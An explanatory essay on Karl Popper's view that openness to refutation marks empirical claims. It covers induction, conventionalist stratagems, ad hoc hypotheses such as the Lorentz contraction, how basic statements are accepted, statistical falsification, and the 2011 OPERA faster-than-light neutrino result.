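# Openness to revision as the mark of empirical claims, and how scientists choose between rival theories

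## What does it mean to call openness to revision the mark of an empirical claim?

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in section 9 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English translation 1959) that what distinguishes empirical statements is their "susceptibility to revision", meaning that "they can be criticized, and superseded by better ones". An empirical statement is one about the world that experience can bear on, such as "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", unlike "a triangle has three sides".

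The same sentence also describes Popper's aim of explaining how science advances, and in particular how scientists choose, "in crucial cases, between conflicting systems of theories". The two matters are connected because Popper thought that experience never proves a theory. Several provisional theories may therefore be standing at any time, and scientists have to decide which to work with. The standard example is Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. They gave different figures for how far starlight shifts as it passes the sun, so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, the measurements that Arthur Eddington made during the eclipse of 1919 could not agree with both.

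### Induction and the Vienna Circle

The widely accepted view in 1934 was that science is distinguished by its inductive method, in which scientists collect observations and infer general laws from them. Popper rejected this view in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of the book, on grounds that go back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. An inductive inference goes from statements about particular cases to a statement about all cases. However many white swans people have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white, because the next swan may be black.

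A general principle such as "what has held in the cases we observed also holds in the others" would close the gap only if it could itself be justified. It is not a truth of logic, since there is no contradiction in a world where it fails. Defending it on the grounds that induction has worked so far uses induction to support induction, and that step needs a further principle to justify it, and so on without end. On Popper's account, weakening the conclusion to "probably all swans are white" does not help, because a principle that justifies probable conclusions needs the same kind of support.

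Popper concluded from this that science involves no induction at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes him as unusual among contemporary philosophers in accepting Hume's critique and then going further than Hume. One can agree that induction has no proof and still think that scientists rely on it every day. The point about revision needs only the weaker thesis that no run of favourable cases proves a law.

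Popper also argued against the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that included Moritz Schlick and Rudolf Carnap. They held that a statement has meaning only if there is some way to verify it, that is, to establish that it is true. This criterion excludes traditional metaphysics, as they intended, but it also excludes the laws of physics, because a law covers an unlimited number of cases and nobody can check them all. Schlick accepted this, saying that a natural law is strictly speaking a prescription for forming statements and not a genuine statement itself. Popper took this as an admission that the criterion had failed, since it was meant to protect science from metaphysics and had excluded both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two of the other difficulties that moved him. The criterion counts "unicorns exist" as scientific, although no search could show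 it to be false, and it fails its own test, because nobody can verify it.

In a 1953 lecture, later printed as *Science* (1957), Popper recalled that since 1919 he had been asking when a theory counts as scientific, which is a separate question from whether it is true or meaningful. He was prompted by an experience with Alfred Adler, the founder of a school of psychology that explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper described to him a child whose case did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and attributed his certainty to his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He noticed that Adler's theory and Sigmund Freud's could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save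 the child, so neither man's behaviour would support either theory.

Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become testable, and he did not conclude that they were talking nonsense. Metaphysical ideas can also help science, and Popper named speculative atomism, the old conjecture that matter consists of atoms, as one that had. His criterion, in his words, "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it". He proposed it as a convention, to be accepted or rejected for its usefulness, whereas the Vienna Circle believed it had found a difference in the nature of things.

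### Black swans and white ravens

The line that Popper proposed rests on the difference between proving a general claim and contradicting it. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan contradicts that claim. The second inference is ordinary deduction, in a pattern logicians call *modus tollens*: if all swans are white, then this swan is white; this swan is not white; so not all swans are white.

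A law can be restated as a denial that something exists. "All swans are white" means the same as "there are no non-white swans", and the law of the conservation of energy can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Popper compared natural laws to prohibitions for this reason in section 15 of his book. Anyone who accepts that there is a perpetual motion machine in a certain workshop has to give up the conservation law.

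By contrast, a claim that something exists, with no limit of place or time, can be verified but not refuted. One white raven would verify "there are white ravens", but no failed search could refute it, because a searcher who has found none in Europe can try Asia, and one who has found none this century can wait for the next.

| Claim | Can observation verify it? | Can observation refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
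| All ravens are black | No | Yes, with one white raven |
| Somewhere, some day, there is a white raven | Yes, with one white raven | No |
| There is a white raven in this aviary now | Yes | Yes, after a full search |
| Every event has a cause | No | No |
| It will rain or not rain here tomorrow | It is true whatever the weather | No |

So a criterion based on refutation puts "there are white ravens" outside empirical science, in a class that Popper labelled "metaphysical". He admitted that this may look dubious at first, and it does, since a single white raven would verify the claim. Chemists had also predicted from the periodic table that elements with certain atomic numbers exist, and nobody wants to call those predictions metaphysics. Popper replied that such claims do not stand alone in practice. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its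 properties from his theory and so told them what to look for. An existence claim can add to the testable content of the theory around it. This seems right as far as it goes. It means that "there will be an X" is testable only to the extent that it comes with details about what the X is like, where it should turn up, and by when.

Popper himself pointed out that the two kinds of claim are logically symmetrical, since each is the denial of the other. The asymmetry arises only because science tests its claims against reports of particular observations, which can contradict a law but never prove one. This does little to weaken his position, since it is hard to see what else anyone would test a law against.

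### From a theory to a test

A law alone predicts nothing about any particular place. Popper observed in a note to section 28 that "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" do not contradict each other. Together they imply only that there are no swans. A prediction also requires facts about the particular case, as Popper illustrated in section 12 with a piece of thread.

The theory is the universal claim that a thread breaks whenever the load on it exceeds its tensile strength. The initial conditions are the particular facts that this thread has a strength of one pound and that somebody has hung two pounds on it. Together, the theory and the initial conditions imply the prediction that this thread will break. In a real laboratory, the derivation also needs further assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the scale used to weigh the load reads correctly.

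In symbols, let T be the theory, C the initial conditions, A the auxiliary hypotheses and P the prediction. If T, C and A together entail P, and P turns out false, then T, C and A are not all true. (The logic does not show which of them is to blame.)

A report such as "here is an unbroken one-pound thread with a two-pound weight on it" contradicts the theory in this example. Popper called such a report a basic statement. It must assert that something observable exists or is happening at a definite place and time, so that other people can check it. This form matters because a law also implies statements that are too easy to satisfy. "All swans are white" implies that if there is a swan at a given spot, it is white. Every spot without a swan satisfies that conditional, and also satisfies "if there is a swan here, it is black". If such statements counted as tests, "all swans are white" and "all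 swans are black" would both gain unlimited confirmations, mostly from places without swans. Only basic statements, which assert more than these conditionals, can contradict a law.

In sections 21 and 22, reprinted in an anthology as *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper starts from the class of all conceivable basic statements, true and false. A theory is falsifiable if it is inconsistent with at least one of them. Popper called the statements that a theory rules out its potential falsifiers. He added that the theory implies that these are false, but implies nothing about whether the basic statements it permits are true or false. A theory can have particular consequences without being falsifiable. From "every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here" it follows that this catastrophe has a cause, but the principle forbids no observation, since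 failing to find a cause is not the same as observing that there is none.

A falsifiable theory is falsified only when scientists have accepted basic statements that contradict it and have found a reproducible effect behind them. A single report that a thread held is not enough, because others must be able to follow the instructions and see it hold again. Falsifiability is a logical property that a true theory can have as easily as a false one, while falsification is a judgment that people make and may have to withdraw. Confusion between the two explains a fair amount of the trouble readers have had with Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the logic is utterly simple but the practice is not, because measurement error or an observer's bias can make an observation seem to conflict with a theory when it does not.

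### Three senses of "open to revision"

"Susceptibility to revision" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the weakest sense, a claim is open to revision if it may be mistaken. Popper held that this is true of every scientific statement, including basic statements, and he denied that scientists must accept any statement merely because it seems impossible to test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him a fallibilist because he held that scientists' current theory may be true, but they could never know that it is. However, fallibility does not distinguish empirical claims from others, since "Somewhere there is a white raven" may also be mistaken, as may much of metaphysics.

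In a stricter sense, a claim is open to revision if it is falsifiable, meaning that an observation could refute it. This depends on what the claim rules out, not on how firmly anybody believes it.

Another question is whether the people who use a claim hold it open to criticism, meaning that they look for what might be wrong with it and would change it or give it up if they found a good reason. This depends on how people behave, and they can treat a claim this way even when no observation could refute it. Popper did so with his own criterion when he invited readers to judge it by its consequences. So if "revisable" means only that people could change a claim or give it up for a good reason, observational or not, the word covers much more than empirical science. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later claimed that it covers every statement. Popper's phrase about criticism and better replacements,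 read on its own, is therefore too broad to distinguish empirical claims from others without the further requirement of falsifiability.

Falsifiability is not sufficient either, and section 9 uses classical mechanics as the example. Classical mechanics rules out a huge range of observable motions, and Popper was willing to call it scientific "to any degree you like". Yet a physicist may decide to defend so successful a system until somebody conclusively disproves it. Nobody ever will, because he can always answer that the experimental results are unreliable, or that the discrepancy is only apparent and will disappear as understanding improves. Popper reported that Newton's defenders often used both answers against Einstein. Both answers are sometimes right, since experiments do go wrong and some discrepancies do disappear. But they are available for any theory at any time, so a person who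 waits for conclusive disproof before reconsidering has in effect decided never to reconsider.

Popper warned in 1934 that anyone who insists on strict proof in the empirical sciences will never learn from experience. In the English edition he added "or strict disproof", because readers kept assuming he required conclusive falsification.

A dogmatist and a critic can write down the same equations of mechanics, so we can't tell the two apart by inspecting the equations. Popper therefore proposed to characterize empirical science by its methods of dealing with scientific systems, by "what we do with them and what we do ...". The logic of falsifiability shows which observations would count against a theory, but whether scientists let them count depends on rules of method, which they have to adopt.

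## Which rules keep a theory open to refutation?

Anyone who wants to keep a theory can always find a way to do so, and several distinguished philosophers of physics in the early twentieth century saw nothing wrong with that. These philosophers, called conventionalists, took the laws of physics to be conventions that people lay down, not descriptions of nature. Popper named the French scientists Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem as the school's chief representatives, and the German philosopher Hugo Dingler as a recent adherent.

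The conventionalists' best argument concerns measurement. Suppose a physicist wants to test the law that a body with no force acting on it moves at a constant speed. She needs an accurate clock, but if she checks it against a second clock, she then has to check the second one too. According to the conventionalists, we call a clock accurate, or a measuring rod rigid, only if the motions we measure with it satisfy the axioms of mechanics we have chosen. No clock reading could then refute those axioms, because a clock whose readings conflicted with them would be inaccurate by definition.

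One can treat other laws in the same way. *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013) gives the example of the inverse-square law, according to which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A conventionalist makes this part of what "gravity" means, so a force that weakened differently would not be gravity. The philosopher Hans Cornelius held in 1931 that "lead melts at about 335°C" is part of the definition of lead, and that a lump with a different melting point would simply not be lead, however much it resembled it. Popper replied that the statement also makes a claim about the element with atomic number 82, whatever we call it, and that this claim could be false. (Modern tables give about 327°C, which would be an awkward thing to find out about a definition.)

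According to conventionalism, the laws of physics are simple, even though nature looks varied, because people made them that way. It also gets rid of the problem of induction, since it treats the laws as definitions, which need no evidence. Popper gave the school credit for showing how much theory and planning go into any experiment, and he doubted that anyone would find an inconsistency in it. He rejected it because he did not ask science for certainty, whereas the conventionalist Dingler sought "a system of knowledge based upon ultimate grounds". While physics develops slowly, the two attitudes lead to much the same behaviour. But when new experiments threaten the accepted system, Popper would welcome them as a way into unknown territory, whereas Dingler saw in the new physics of his day the "total collapse of science".

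### Four ways to save a theory

Popper imagined a conventionalist objecting to his criterion. The conventionalist agrees that nobody can verify a theory, but adds that nobody can falsify one either, because there are always ways to bring it into agreement with the facts. Popper listed four of these ways. For example, someone could easily use them to defend the theory that a thread breaks whenever the load exceeds its tensile strength, even after a one-pound thread has held a two-pound weight.

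A defender of the theory can introduce an ad hoc hypothesis, one made up to save the theory. She might suppose that some unknown influence strengthened the thread while the weight was on it. She can change a definition. If "tensile strength" means the load at which a thread actually breaks, then this was never a one-pound thread, and the theory is true whatever any thread does. She can doubt the experimenter, who may have misread the scale or may be lying. Or she can doubt the theoretician, and say that a cleverer physicist will one day derive the surprising result from the theory. Dingler, for example, believed that someone would eventually derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation.

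Any of these replies may be correct, and Popper thought physicists were sometimes right to doubt people who report occult phenomena. So it would be foolish to forbid scientists from ever questioning a measurement or adding a hypothesis. The rules have to separate cases where scientists learn something by doing so from cases where they only protect the theory.

Popper called the conventionalist's objections "incontestable", since a system's logical form does not show whether people are using it as a set of definitions or as an empirical theory. He concluded that the only way to avoid conventionalism is to decide not to use its methods. He quoted the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black, who had already seen the problem: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Black added that this pleases the imagination but does not advance knowledge.

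### The rules and what they prevent

Popper stated his rules throughout the book, wherever he needed them. The philosopher Ian Jarvie collected them in 2001 and called them Popper's "Proto-constitution of science". Mapping Ignorance's *Karl Popper's 'constitution of science' (1)* sets out the most important ones. These rules and the countermoves Popper proposed against the four stratagems include the following.

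| Rule | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| No other rule may protect a statement in science from falsification (the "supreme rule") | Exempting a favourite law by a rule of procedure |
| Testing has no end | Declaring a theory finally verified |
| A hypothesis that has stood up to tests stays until there is a good reason to drop it | Dropping a theory because it is out of fashion |
| An auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the system more testable | Explaining away a failed prediction at no cost |
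| A changed definition creates a new system, which scientists must examine afresh | Keeping credit for tests that the theory passed under another meaning |
| A repeatable experiment stands unless counter-experiments tell against it | Dismissing a result by casting doubt on the experimenter |
| A promise of some future derivation counts for nothing | Putting off a refutation for ever |
| Anyone who criticizes a rival theory must try the same criticism on their own | Double standards |
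| The search for universal laws and causal explanations goes on | Writing off an awkward event as inexplicable |
| Scientists should prefer the theories that they can test most severely | Retreating into vagueness |

Popper's supreme rule, to keep theories falsifiable, governs the choice of the other rules. The rule that testing has no end does not follow logically from this aim, but a theory that everyone has agreed to stop testing is no longer falsifiable in practice. Popper says that a scientist "retires from the game" by regarding a statement as finally verified.

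The rule against dropping a hypothesis without good reason, by contrast, protects theories. A good reason can be that a consequence of the hypothesis has turned out false, but Popper also accepted the arrival of a more testable replacement. A theory can therefore be replaced without having been refuted, which is what he meant by "superseded" in his phrase about revision.

No observation could refute the principle that every event has a cause. Popper suggested that this principle, like several other metaphysical doctrines, is a methodological rule that people have mistaken for a fact about the world. The rule is to keep looking for causal explanations, and a scientist can follow it without claiming to know that there always is one.

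The rule about auxiliary hypotheses matters most, because scientists usually deal with a failed prediction by adding a new hypothesis. Popper thought that a new hypothesis strengthens a system if it makes the system more testable, because the system then forbids more. He said scientists should treat the amended system as a new one and ask whether it would be a real advance. He made an exception for small assumptions about particular events, such as the assumption that one unrepeatable measurement was a mistake. These do no harm, presumably because anyone who can produce the effect again can still refute the theory.

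### Was the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction ad hoc?

Popper illustrated the auxiliary rule with one hypothesis that satisfies it and one that, he thought, does not. The first is Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle of 1925, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. This rules out arrangements of electrons that physicists had considered possible, so it gives experimenters more ways to prove the theory of the atom wrong.

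The bad one came out of the search for the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. If the Earth moves through the ether, the motion should affect light in a laboratory. To detect this effect, Albert Michelson, later with Edward Morley, split a beam of light and sent the halves along two arms at right angles (Giovanelli 2017, *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*). Mirrors returned them to the starting point, where they combined into a pattern of light and dark fringes.

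Let both arms have length L, let c be the speed of light through the ether and v the speed of the apparatus. Light on the arm that points along the motion travels at c − v one way and c + v the other, relative to the apparatus, so the round trip takes

L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²).

On the arm that points across the motion it takes

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²),

which is slightly less. Rotating the apparatus exchanges the roles of the two arms, so the fringes should move. Michelson and Morley did not find the shift that the theory required.

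George FitzGerald and, independently, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion. Multiplying the first travel time by this factor makes it equal to the second, so the predicted shift disappears. They thought bodies shrink because motion through the ether affects the forces between molecules. But MathPages notes that Lorentz had to assume that these forces respond to motion as electromagnetic forces do, and admitted that his only real justification was that this accounted for Michelson's result.

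In 1934 Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. In his view, only Einstein's relativity, which predicted new effects, was an advance.

This was wrong, as the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959, and the formulas show why. After the contraction, light takes the same time on both arms, but that time is still (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), which depends on v. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the travel times differ by

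2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)),

and this difference must change as the Earth's rotation and orbit change the speed of the laboratory through the ether. The fringes should therefore drift over days and months even if nobody touches the apparatus. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported in 1932 that they did not. So an experiment had already gone against Popper's example of an untestable hypothesis two years before his book came out. A defender of the ether could still add that moving clocks run slow by the same factor, which cancels the remaining dependence on v. Giovanelli reports that, according to Grünbaum, the theory with both amendments accounts for all the optical experiments that support special relativity.

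Popper acknowledged his mistake in a note. He kept the contraction hypothesis as an example, but only for the weaker point that some hypotheses are more ad hoc than others, since he considered it less testable than special relativity.

It is harder than it looks to say what "less testable" means. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sets out an argument that Grünbaum published in 1976. The natural definition is that one system has more content than another if it implies everything that the other implies, and something else besides. But a new auxiliary hypothesis usually replaces an old one and contradicts it. The ether theory with rigid rods implies that Michelson's fringes move, and with shrinking rods it implies that they don't, so neither system implies everything that the other does. By this definition, replacing an auxiliary hypothesis with an incompatible one never increases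 content. Popper also had a numerical measure, one minus the probability of the theory, but he held that every universal theory has probability zero, which gives them all the same content. (Pauli's principle looks less troublesome, since it was closer to a pure addition.)

Worrall accepts that this defeats Popper's definitions but thinks that the idea behind them still holds, at least for large changes of theory. Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, because gravity is very slightly weaker at the top of a tower. But it does imply a law so close to Galileo's that no observation of the fall could tell the two apart, whereas Galileo's law does not imply even an approximation of Newton's theory. For ordinary amendments, it is probably most practical to list the observations that would count against the new system and check whether any of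 them come from tests that did not apply to the old one.

Physicists called the contraction ad hoc, but they do not seem to have been concerned with its testability. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* collects their remarks. Einstein found such explanations "highly unsatisfactory", and Michelson called this one "rather artificial". Lorentz, replying to criticism from Poincaré, conceded that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". The historian Gerald Holton observed that nobody proposed the hypothesis's new predictions as decisive tests of it.

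Schindler's own view is that a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. He illustrates this with the old Earth-centred astronomy. Observers never see Mercury more than 28° from the Sun, or Venus more than 47°. To fit these limits, Ptolemaic astronomers put each planet on a small circle and assumed that the circle's centre always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun, though nothing else in their system gave a reason for that assumption. In Copernicus's system the two planets cannot stray further, because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, is more sceptical and concludes that scientists who call a hypothesis "ad hoc" are only expressing their own taste, and may withdraw the label when new data come in. But a judgment is not a matter of taste just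 because scientists disagree about it or change their minds.

Schindler's account fits the history better than Popper's does, but it describes a different fault. A hypothesis can be arbitrary and still expose a theory to new tests, as the contraction did. Schindler's example of a productive ad hoc hypothesis is Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete quantities, which Planck disliked and physicists spent decades trying to justify. A ban on arbitrary hypotheses would have excluded it. An amendment keeps a theory open to refutation if the amended system has new consequences that somebody can check. Finding out whether it does takes work, and the proposer's motive does not settle the question.

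### Why these rules?

Popper compared his rules to those of chess. They are conventions and can't be derived from logic. He also thought that we couldn't discover them by observing scientists, because we first have to decide whom to call a scientist. As Mapping Ignorance notes, Popper agreed with the conventionalists that science contains a conventional element, but unlike them he located it in the choice of rules rather than in the acceptance of laws.

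On why anyone should choose these conventions, Popper said that his only reason for proposing his criterion was that it is fruitful, since it clarifies many problems and exposes inconsistencies in older theories of knowledge.

Comparing Popper's rules to those of chess does little to justify them. Oliva (2021), in *O convencionalismo metametodológico de Popper*, asks whether the rules are constitutive or regulative. The rules of chess are constitutive because the game doesn't exist without them, while traffic rules are regulative because people would drive anyway. If Popper's rules are constitutive, someone who breaks them is playing a different game, and we have no reason yet to prefer Popper's. But people did science long before 1934, which suggests that the rules are regulative. They would then have to be justified by what science is for.

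Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, argues that Popper has no such justification. If the aim of science is just to accept and reject theories by Popper's rules, following them trivially achieves the aim, but we have no reason to value the result. If the aim is to find errors or approach the truth, someone has to show that these rules offer a better hope of doing so than others would. Maxwell imagines one theory that survives only through many auxiliary hypotheses and has predicted nothing new, and a rival that keeps making striking, successful predictions. Popper's rules favour the rival. But the universe might be such that the successful theories lead us further into error, while the unsuccessful one contains the truth. Popper cannot reply that success makes a theory more likely to be true, because that would be induction.

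Popper could say that his rules are also conjectures, as open to criticism as any theory, which would make his position coherent. Maxwell anticipated this reply and found it unsatisfactory, because Popper's principles give no reason to prefer one conjecture about method to another. Maxwell also endorses a more practical objection from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed and criticized Popper's ideas. Lakatos objected that, on Popper's account, the fact that a theory has passed severe tests gives an engineer no reason to rely on it.

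The philosopher Larry Laudan held instead that the methods and aims of science can change for good reasons, just as its theories do, and that we should judge a method by how well it has served its purpose. In *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, Sankey (1996) examines Laudan's dispute with Worrall, who thinks that science needs some fixed principles of method to avoid relativism, the view that no method is better than another except by its own standards. Popper could not use Laudan's solution in any case, because it relies on inferring future success from past success.

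Maxwell's objection seems to me decisive against the claim that Popper's rules, defended without induction, lead towards the truth. It does much less damage to the rules themselves, because most people accept that past performance is some guide to the future and can follow the rules for that reason. *Falsifikationismus ohne Festsetzungen* (2021) argues that one can also keep Popper's falsificationism while dropping his view that its principles are stipulations. A modest defence, which assumes very little, is that someone who answers every failed prediction with a conventionalist stratagem may still change theories, perhaps for simplicity, but never because of what anybody observed. Anyone who wants observation to be able to correct them therefore has a reason to give up the stratagems, even with no guarantee that the corrections will change the right part of a theory.

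Another familiar complaint is that following Popper's rules strictly would hold science back, for example by making scientists reject a promising theory before anyone has had time to develop it. Maxwell thinks this is true but not very damaging, because the rules are a long-term strategy, and any such strategy, in war or chess as much as in science, allows short-term exceptions. But a dogmatist can call every exception short-term. A scientist who protects a young theory from bad results can answer the suspicion of dogmatism by saying beforehand what the theory has to achieve, and by when, to justify that protection.

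## When does an observation refute a theory?

All these rules require an observation that conflicts with the theory, and reports of observations can be wrong too. Suppose an experimenter reports that a one-pound thread has held a two-pound weight, and a critic doubts that the weight was really two pounds. They can weigh it on another scale. If the critic doubts that scale as well, they can test it with a standard weight, and so on. Popper held that investigators can test any basic statement in this way, by deriving further statements from it, and that the procedure "has no natural end". So to refute a theory, investigators must stop somewhere and accept a basic statement, at least for the time being.

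### Where testing stops

The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries set out the difficulty around 1830. To avoid accepting statements dogmatically, scientists have to justify them. But if only a statement can justify another statement, the justifications never end. Fries concluded that perception must provide the justification. In his view, someone who sees a table has immediate knowledge, and this justifies what she says about the table.

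Popper rejected this because even the plainest report, such as "Here is a glass of water", is a hypothesis that claims more than anyone can see. Calling something water means expecting it to behave in a law-like way, for example to freeze when it gets cold enough, and no single look can establish that it will.

Carnap and Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle, tried to avoid talking about perceptions by talking about the sentences that record them, which they called protocol sentences. In Neurath's example, Otto notes at 3.17 that at 3.16 he said to himself that at 3.15 there was a table in the room, which Otto observed. Carnap at first held that protocol sentences need no confirmation and serve as the basis for all other sentences, though he soon revised this view. Neurath thought that when a protocol sentence conflicts with the accepted system, scientists may either change the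 system or delete the sentence.

Popper considered Neurath's view an advance, but an incomplete one, because Neurath gave no rules for deleting protocol sentences. If people may drop any report they find inconvenient, they can defend any system, whatever they observe. Popper also thought protocol sentences were a poor place to stop testing, because it is much harder to check what Otto was thinking at 3.16 than to look at the table, which anyone can do.

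Popper proposed that scientists stop testing when they reach statements that are especially easy to test, on which different investigators are likely to agree. If they disagree, they keep testing, and if they never agree, he would say that they were not dealing with an observable event. Where to stop is a decision, but the theory under test determines what the experimenters need to find out, and anyone who doubts a statement can reopen the matter by saying how to test it. Popper admitted that accepted basic statements resemble dogmas, since people stop arguing for them, but he thought this harmless because they can always start again.

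He compared the decision to the verdict of a jury. The jury answers a question of fact, such as whether the defendant took the money. The law determines which question the court puts to them, as a theory determines what the experimenter looks for. The judge then combines the verdict with the law to deduce a judgment, much as a scientist combines a basic statement with a theory. Unlike the judge, the jurors don't have to give reasons, and one can challenge their verdict only by showing that they broke the rules of procedure. The verdict may still be false, which is why courts can quash it.

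The analogy also illustrates Popper's claim that experience does not justify a basic statement. The jurors' convictions lead to their verdict, but the same convictions could produce another under a different voting rule. Similarly, what an experimenter sees may cause her to accept a statement, but on Popper's view it justifies the statement no more than thumping the table would.

### Why one stray result is not enough

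A single accepted report is not enough to refute a theory, so scientists have to describe the reproducible effect behind it in a general claim, which Popper called a falsifying hypothesis. In the thread example, this might be "threads of this make, with a strength of one pound, hold two pounds when the air is damp". The claim is more modest than the theory, but it is falsifiable, and it must have passed the experimenters' tests. The reports of particular threads support the falsifying hypothesis, and together they refute the theory.

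Popper mentioned old reports of sea serpents, which could not meet this requirement. Scientists suspend judgment on these reports rather than declare that the sailors were lying, because someone who doubts the story has no procedure for going to see a serpent.

The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how many times scientists have to reproduce an effect for it to count as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases they don't have to reproduce it even once. If someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, that report is enough to refute "all ravens are black", provided that others can test it. If the birds have died before a sceptic arrives, he can still question witnesses and examine documents. So "reproducible" means that other people have some way to check, and repeating the observation is the most common way.

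Refutation is therefore more like confirmation than the black swan example suggests. A falsifying hypothesis is usually general, so repeated observations cannot prove it any more than they can prove a theory. If the hypothesis is true, the theory must be false, but the hypothesis is itself a conjecture.

### What counts against a statistical theory?

Many scientific theories only give probabilities, and for these even the deduction fails. Take the hypothesis that a coin is fair, so that each toss has a probability of ½ of landing heads, independently of the others. In n = 10,000 tosses the expected number of heads is n/2 = 5,000, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that number, is

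√(n × ½ × ½) = √2,500 = 50.

Suppose that the coin gives 5,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, which is ten standard deviations more than expected. A fair coin has about a one in 10²³ chance of giving at least that many. Because this chance is not zero, the result doesn't contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A second run with 5,500 heads wouldn't contradict it either, since both runs could be part of one long, unusual stretch. No finite number of tosses could settle by logic alone whether the coin is fair.

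Popper acknowledged that this looked like a "fatal blow" to his criterion, since physicists do test probabilities and reject some of them. If they did not, he argued, they could suppose that every particle in the universe moves at random, and calculate how long the universe would have to last before there was a period in which everything moved, by accident, as the law of gravity requires. That time would be fantastically long but finite, so they could "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, as a coincidence.

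His solution was another methodological rule, that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. They agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory ruled them out, which makes the theory falsifiable in practice.

Improbability can't be the whole criterion, because each exact sequence of 10,000 heads and tails has the same tiny probability, including the perfectly balanced ones. The rule excludes systematic deviations that people can predict and reproduce. If other people toss the coin 10,000 times and also get about 5,500 heads, the hypothesis of fairness counts as refuted under the rule. If they get about 5,000, the first result was not a reproducible effect. It may have been a freak result or, much more plausibly, a counting error, but nobody can now find out. Popper said the same about a physicist who happens to see all the molecules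 of a gas withdraw into one part of its container.

Popper argued that for large samples it hardly matters exactly how small a probability scientists agree to neglect, and one can check this for the coin. The table shows, for three choices of that probability, how far the percentage of heads may stray from 50% before the rule excludes the result.

| Probability neglected | Permitted deviation, 10,000 tosses | Permitted deviation, 100 million tosses |
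| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 0.016 points |
| 1 in a million | 2.4 points | 0.024 points |
| 1 in a billion | 3.1 points | 0.031 points |

A threshold a million times stricter permits a deviation less than twice as large. 5,500 heads is five percentage points away from 50%, so all three thresholds exclude it. A gas has vastly more than 100 million molecules, so the permitted deviations are far smaller than any instrument could detect, and a physicist does not need to choose a threshold.

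This argument works well for gas pressure but not for most of the statistics that people actually argue about. With 5,120 heads, which is 2.4 standard deviations from expectation, the verdict depends entirely on where the line is. Popper later doubted his claim that other cases would reduce to that of the gas "without much difficulty", and wrote that they require subtle statistical methods. (How much a result like 5,120 heads should change anyone's confidence in the coin is a further question, for which many statisticians use Bayes' theorem.)

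### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. The result met a demanding statistical standard and contradicted one of the best-tested claims in physics. The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam produced at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, compared the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos with the time light would take to cover the same distance in a vacuum, about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, a lead of about 18 metres.

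The team gave a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error, which covers possible faults in the apparatus, of 7.4. Combining them gives

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds,

so the effect was 60.7/10.1 ≈ 6.0 standard deviations from zero. A fluctuation of that size has a probability of around one in a billion.

The team had measured carefully. They knew the length of the neutrinos' path, 731,278 metres, to within 20 centimetres, and their position monitoring had registered a 7-centimetre shift during the earthquake of April 2009. The German metrology institute used a portable device to check the link between the clocks at the two ends. When the team split a smaller sample by energy, the neutrinos also seemed early in both halves.

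Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 also counted against OPERA's result. Any difference between their speed and that of light was less than two parts in a billion, and OPERA's figure was more than ten thousand times larger. But the supernova neutrinos had much lower energies, so the two results did not strictly conflict. Adam and colleagues declined to offer any theoretical interpretation and said they would keep looking for unknown errors.

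That winter the OPERA team found a fault in its timing system. A satellite receiver on the surface sent time signals down an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre to the experiment's master clock. The team had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007, by two methods, and got about 40,996 nanoseconds. In December 2011 they found it was 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to an optical cable that was not properly connected. Less light was reaching the device that converted the signal into an electrical pulse, so the device responded late. This made the underground clock run behind, so it recorded too early a time for each neutrino. When the team connected the cable properly, the delay returned to 40,994 nanoseconds.

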